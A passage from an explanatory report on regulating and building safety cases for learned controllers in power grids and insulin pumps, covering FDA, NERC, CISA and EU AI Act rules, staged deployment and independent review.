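Chinese companies appear to allow more automation in virtual power plants, which coordinate many small batteries and flexible electricity users as one power station. Dialogue Earth cites state media reports that AI systems in Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong predict demand, dispatch power and encourage customers to use electricity at off-peak times. It is unclear from the reports whether these systems use reinforcement learning. Charging one battery at the wrong time usually does less harm than sending a wrong command to a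 major power station, but wrongly charging thousands at once could still strain a grid.

None of these accounts describes a reinforcement learning controller with authority over a transmission grid, or an operator running one in shadow mode in 2026. Operators are still helping researchers prepare for such uses, for example by contributing to *RL2Grid*, and they may also run trials that they don't report publicly.

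### Missing reports of failure

Almost all the results from live equipment come from teams that built the controller or companies that used it. They have more reason to publish a successful trial than an abandoned one, because a failed pilot can embarrass a supplier, reveal a weakness in a plant or seem too dull to write up.

Unreported failures can make a controller look far safer than it is. Suppose 100 plants try one, 30 abandon it after it breaks a limit, and the other 70 publish reports without a violation. A reader who applied the rule of three to those reports would put the failure rate below about 4%, although the true rate was 30%. The calculation works only if the reader knows about every trial.

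A lack of published results does not always mean that a controller failed. The closed-loop pilot in Jiangsu may have lost its funding or staff, or the company may have kept the results confidential. A pilot can also end because retraining the policy after every network change costs more than the controller saves in energy. That expense would matter to other utilities even if the controller never did anything unsafe.

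Trial registries are a partial remedy in medicine. For example, anyone can see from the overdue entry for the AI Clinician study that a result is missing. Power companies could likewise register a pilot before it starts, stating its duration, the controller it will be compared with and what would make them stop it. Khan wrote that setbacks would provide valuable lessons for PJM, but other operators can learn from them only if the company publishes what went wrong.

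## What standards and regulators ask for

Regulators appear to have no rules specifically for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in medicine or on the grid, so developers must follow more general ones. Medical regulators assess a product before anyone can sell it. Grid reliability standards bind the company that runs the network, whatever software it uses. The European Union's AI Act covers both sectors, but as of December 2026 its main requirements for them do not yet apply.

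### Risk management for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that regulators in the United States and the EU recognise. A manufacturer lists the ways its device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand.

Suppose a glucose sensor reads high enough to cause a dangerous insulin overdose on one night in 10,000, and one such overdose in 100 causes a seizure. The risk is then one seizure per million nights, or three or four a year among 10,000 wearers. ISO 14971 contains no figure for acceptable risk, so the manufacturer has to choose one and defend it.

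To reduce the risk, the manufacturer first tries to change the design, for example by capping the hourly dose. If that is not enough, it adds protection such as an alarm, and uses written warnings only as a last resort. It must also check that no safety measure creates a new danger, as false blockage alarms in insulin pumps did. After release, it must keep collecting reports and revise its estimates.

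The probability of a software fault is hard to estimate. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, manufacturers deciding how strictly to develop their software must therefore assume that it will fail. Only protection outside the software can justify a less strict class. If a learned policy controls a pump, a separate limit on the dose counts as such protection, but a good record in simulation does not.

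### US rules for automated insulin dosing

In December 2019 the FDA created a device category called the "interoperable automated glycemic controller". It covers software that calculates doses from glucose readings and commands a connected pump. These products are in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and must meet "special controls". The manufacturer must provide clinical data from the kind of people who will use the controller and show that they can use it safely. It must also show that treatment stays safe when the sensor or pump loses its connection. The FDA can demand further data after release to look for rare harm.

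The category is in regular use. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), dated 3 February, cleared Medtronic software that responds to predicted low glucose. 510(k) clearance requires a new product to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A learned policy could qualify in principle, but it would need a more demanding review if the FDA decided that it raised different safety questions from existing controllers.

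Software that only recommends changes to insulin treatment has its own device category, also class II, according to Innolitics' regulatory database entry *21 CFR 862.1358*. A developer who starts with an advisory system is therefore still subject to device regulation.

The Omnipod 5, an approved insulin delivery system, has a fallback for lost sensor data. Innolitics reports that after 20 minutes without data, the system delivers no more than the wearer's preprogrammed background insulin. This limits the danger of dosing without current glucose readings, but it cannot correct glucose that is already too high.

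FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers any device that measures the body and adjusts treatment by itself, which would include a learned controller for a vasopressor drip. Its recommendations on design, laboratory testing, animal studies and labelling are not binding. Lenz discusses an earlier draft in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* and explains that such devices bring new risks because the patient becomes part of the control loop and clinicians may be less involved when the patient's condition changes.

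### Policies that keep learning after release

A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a major change to approved software. For AI, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews along with the original product. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

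FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out a plan in which the manufacturer describes its intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For an insulin controller, the plan might allow retraining every three months on new sensor data if each version causes no more low glucose than the last in a fixed set of tests. Extending the controller to young children would still require a new application.

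The guidance allows automatic updates and updates that differ between patients. But a policy that changes itself after every glucose reading fits the guidance poorly, because nobody can test each new version before it gives a dose. A developer would find it easier to freeze the policy, retrain it elsewhere and release tested versions. The controller could still adapt to its wearer within limits, for example by scaling doses up or down by up to 10%, if the developer had tested the whole range.

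Repeated updates also weaken the tests. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse than its predecessor. If the developer submits 20 such versions to independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reusing the same test patients also makes the tests less reliable, because developers gradually learn what those patients need. A good plan would therefore include fresh test data and a way to restore the previous version.

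Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a system that continues to learn after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the developer specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment.

### Reliability standards for grid operators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that US law makes mandatory once the federal energy regulator approves them. These standards require transmission operators to keep certified staff on duty and to assess their network at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a component failed. Power plants normally have to follow the voltage schedule that the transmission operator gives them. In the EU, a 2017 regulation also requires transmission operators to simulate the loss of components and prepare measures to keep the grid within limits.

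None of these rules addresses learned controllers directly. A utility may use one, but it cannot pass its responsibility for N-1 security to a software supplier. A controller that acts every five minutes could also take six actions between half-hourly assessments, so each action would need its own check.

NERC has examined AI in real-time operations in a white paper, according to the American Public Power Association, but white papers are not binding. NERC's mandatory standards cover only the high-voltage network, so a controller for rooftop solar panels on a local network would mostly come under connection standards and local rules.

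The most detailed official advice comes from nine security agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Their voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers the computer systems that run physical equipment such as power stations and waterworks. It recommends that operators first consider whether an established technology would work. If they choose AI, it recommends limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before staff notice it.

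CISA also recommends that operators set thresholds for switching back to a conventional system, record the AI's inputs and outputs, and train staff to work without it. It advises testing first on simple equipment, then on realistic set-ups with real hardware, and only then on the live system. The guidance doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or length of trial. CISA acknowledges that international AI standards mostly cover office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

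### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after release. These systems can include safety components in electricity supply and medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for electricity supply and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

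Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a policy would count as a significant change. If it did, a company could avoid the new duties by keeping an old policy, even when retraining would make the system safer.

A closed-loop insulin controller would almost certainly be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because EU device law puts such systems in its highest risk class, which requires outside assessment. Some of the Act's duties may overlap with existing device rules. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where equally strict product rules can replace parts of the Act.

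For a grid controller, the answer depends on whether it is a "safety component". The amended definition covers parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and parts whose failure endangers them. Software used only to improve performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that sets voltages to save energy could still qualify, since a bad setting might disconnect power plants. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, the company using the system must also be one that its government has designated as critical.

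It is harder to determine whether software that proposes voltage settings is high-risk, because no example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, covers it. On that page, software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk. Software that warns staff of a likely outage is not, because they have other safeguards and can run the grid without it. Having a person approve each voltage change would not resolve the question, since ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that human oversight alone does not remove high-risk status.

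### What a safety case contains

A developer could meet all these rules without explaining why the controller is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear plants and, after the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire killed 167 people, began requiring them for offshore installations. The FDA recommended them for infusion pumps in 2014. The grid standards and the AI Act do not require one for a voltage controller.

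A safety case links each claim to its evidence through an argument. The claim might be that a controller will keep voltages below 1.05 per unit next year, and the evidence might be a year of records showing that it did. The argument, which is often the weakest part of the case, is that next year will be similar.

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn the argument. One example is a recorded value of 1.06, which would show that the controller can break the limit. Another is a faulty meter that reads 0.01 too low. In that case the claim might still be true, but the records would no longer support it.

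### A safety case for a voltage controller

Suppose a transmission company wants a learned controller to help manage voltage in one region. Every five minutes, the controller proposes switching reactors or changing power plants' voltage settings. At first, these proposals are only advisory. No regulator has set thresholds for such a controller, so the numbers below are illustrative.

The main claim should be only that one version of the controller, advising certified staff in this region, does not make a dangerous voltage more likely than current procedures do. The claim applies only to network layouts on an agreed list and to readings less than 30 seconds old. Predicted voltages must stay between 0.96 and 1.04 per unit, which leaves a margin of 0.01 inside the permitted band. If any of these conditions is not met, the controller makes no proposal.

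The company then lists the hazards. The controller might propose a harmful setting, rely on old data, leave the grid unable to survive a line failure, or distract staff in an emergency. An attacker might also tamper with it. For each hazard, the company makes a more specific claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see only proposals that keep the grid within limits, even after the loss of any one component | A separate program simulates each loss; engineers test it with 3,000 unsafe proposals | The program and the controller use the same wrong line data |
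| The controller works from current readings | Tests with frozen, missing and delayed readings | Meters that share a communication link fail together |
| Staff refuse bad proposals and are not distracted | Unannounced bad proposals during simulated emergencies | Staff check less carefully after months of good advice |
| Protection still works if the controller fails | Relays and local voltage regulators use their own sensors and take no commands from it | Relays disconnect equipment, which can spread a disturbance |
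| The grid can run without the controller | Regular shifts with the controller off | Staff cannot act quickly enough in an emergency |
| Outsiders cannot tamper with the controller | One-way data link, signed software, simulated attacks | An attacker falsifies the readings instead |

The first claim matters most. In a year of shadow mode, the controller would make about 105,000 proposals. If none were dangerous, the rule of three would put the upper bound at three dangerous proposals a year. By the same rule, if the checking program blocked all 3,000 unsafe test proposals, it would miss at most about one in 1,000. At those rates, about one dangerous proposal would get through every 330 years. If relays and local regulators prevented nine out of ten of the resulting blackouts, there would be about one blackout every 3,300 years.

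If one dangerous proposal in 100 resulted from wrong line data that the checking program also uses, the program would miss all of these. A dangerous proposal would then get through about once in 30 years and cause a blackout about once in 300 years, which would fail a target of one in 1,000 years. A longer shadow trial would do little to fix this. The company would do better to build the checking program's model from separate measurements.

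There should also be evidence that the fallback works. Returning control to staff would not be enough in an emergency as fast as the 2025 Iberian blackout. If the controller stops, local automatic regulators should take over at once, using fixed rules that engineers have tested without the controller.

Cybersecurity becomes harder as the controller gains authority. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. That works if the system only recommends actions, because staff can enter the ones they approve. A closed-loop controller has to send commands to the equipment, so the company would need to justify the connection's security another way, for example by showing that a simple device at the boundary rejects any command outside a fixed range.

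The company must also monitor whether the grid still responds as it did during the tests. Suppose an action should change the voltage by 0.02, but new solar plants have made the grid 20% more sensitive, so the prediction is off by 0.004. If random fluctuations are also about 0.004, the error is hard to detect from a single action. Averaging over 25 independent actions reduces the fluctuations to about 0.0008, which makes the error easier to detect. At one action every five minutes, this takes about two hours. Such monitoring could detect gradual change but would be too slow for a sudden collapse.

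### From shadow mode to closed-loop control

The company can increase the controller's authority in stages.

| Stage | What the controller may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record proposals | A full year with no unexplained dangerous proposal, and results at least as good as optimal power flow |
| Advice | Show checked proposals to staff, who approve each one | Another year in which measured voltages match predictions and no dangerous proposal passes the checking program |
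| Limited closed loop | Switch up to two reactors an hour in normal conditions | A new safety case for any wider authority |

During the advice stage, dangerous proposals that staff refuse and proposals that they quietly adjust should still count against the controller, because nobody will be there to refuse or adjust them in closed loop. The company therefore needs a record of what the controller proposed, what staff did and why.

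The utility should also agree on the conditions for withdrawal before the trial begins, when nobody has much stake in continuing. It would suspend the controller if readings were old or the network layout was unfamiliar, and restart it once conditions returned to normal. The controller would go back to shadow mode if it caused a voltage violation or if the checking program approved an unsafe action. Any retrained version would also go back to shadow mode, though replaying old data could shorten the trial. If engineers could not explain a dangerous action, they would withdraw the controller altogether.

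### How the case changes for insulin

A safety case for an insulin controller would cover the same topics, but the details would differ.

| Item | Insulin controller |
|---|---|
| Operating limits | Adults with type 1 diabetes using a named sensor, pump and insulin; not during pregnancy or serious illness |
| Main hazards | Overdose, false sensor readings, a blocked tube, unannounced meals |
| Evidence | Simulated patients, then supervised trials, then home use by a wide range of people |
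| Independent protection | Limits on hourly doses and active insulin, enforced by the pump; finger-prick tests |
| Fallback | Preprogrammed background insulin, or injections if the pump fails |
| Cybersecurity | Secure links between sensor, phone and pump |
| Monitoring | Changes in each wearer's low glucose and insulin needs; injury reports from all wearers |
| Stages | Shadow mode beside an approved controller, advice on daily settings, supervised nights in closed loop, home use |
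| Withdrawal | Return to the approved controller; a recall if many wearers are at risk |

The advice stage is less informative for insulin control than for voltage control. Control-room staff can approve the same five-minute actions that the controller would later take by itself, but advice on a pump's daily settings tests a different task from automatic dosing. Developers of insulin controllers therefore have to rely more on closely supervised use and on simulation, which the FDA accepts in place of animal trials for this purpose.

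A faulty software update could reach every wearer at once, so the manufacturer should release each update to a small group first and wait long enough for problems to appear.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

People who write a safety case usually want to use the system, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

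The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had missed the serious fire risk from a hot air duct close to the fuel system. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

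Independent reviewers, the usual proposed check on a safety case, help only if they challenge it properly. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised the adviser for approving work it had not examined carefully enough.

Reviewers of a learned controller would need its logs, the simulator and the power to delay its release. They should choose some of the tests themselves and search for conditions in which the controller fails, instead of only checking the developer's results. Someone outside the project should appoint them. They would also need to understand this kind of software, which EU law now recognises as a separate skill by including "AI systems that learn from their environment" as a category in the list that defines which systems an outside assessor is qualified to judge.

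Those assessors will examine insulin controllers but usually not voltage controllers, because the AI Act lets developers of safety components for electricity supply assess their own systems. A grid company that wants an independent review would have to arrange one itself.
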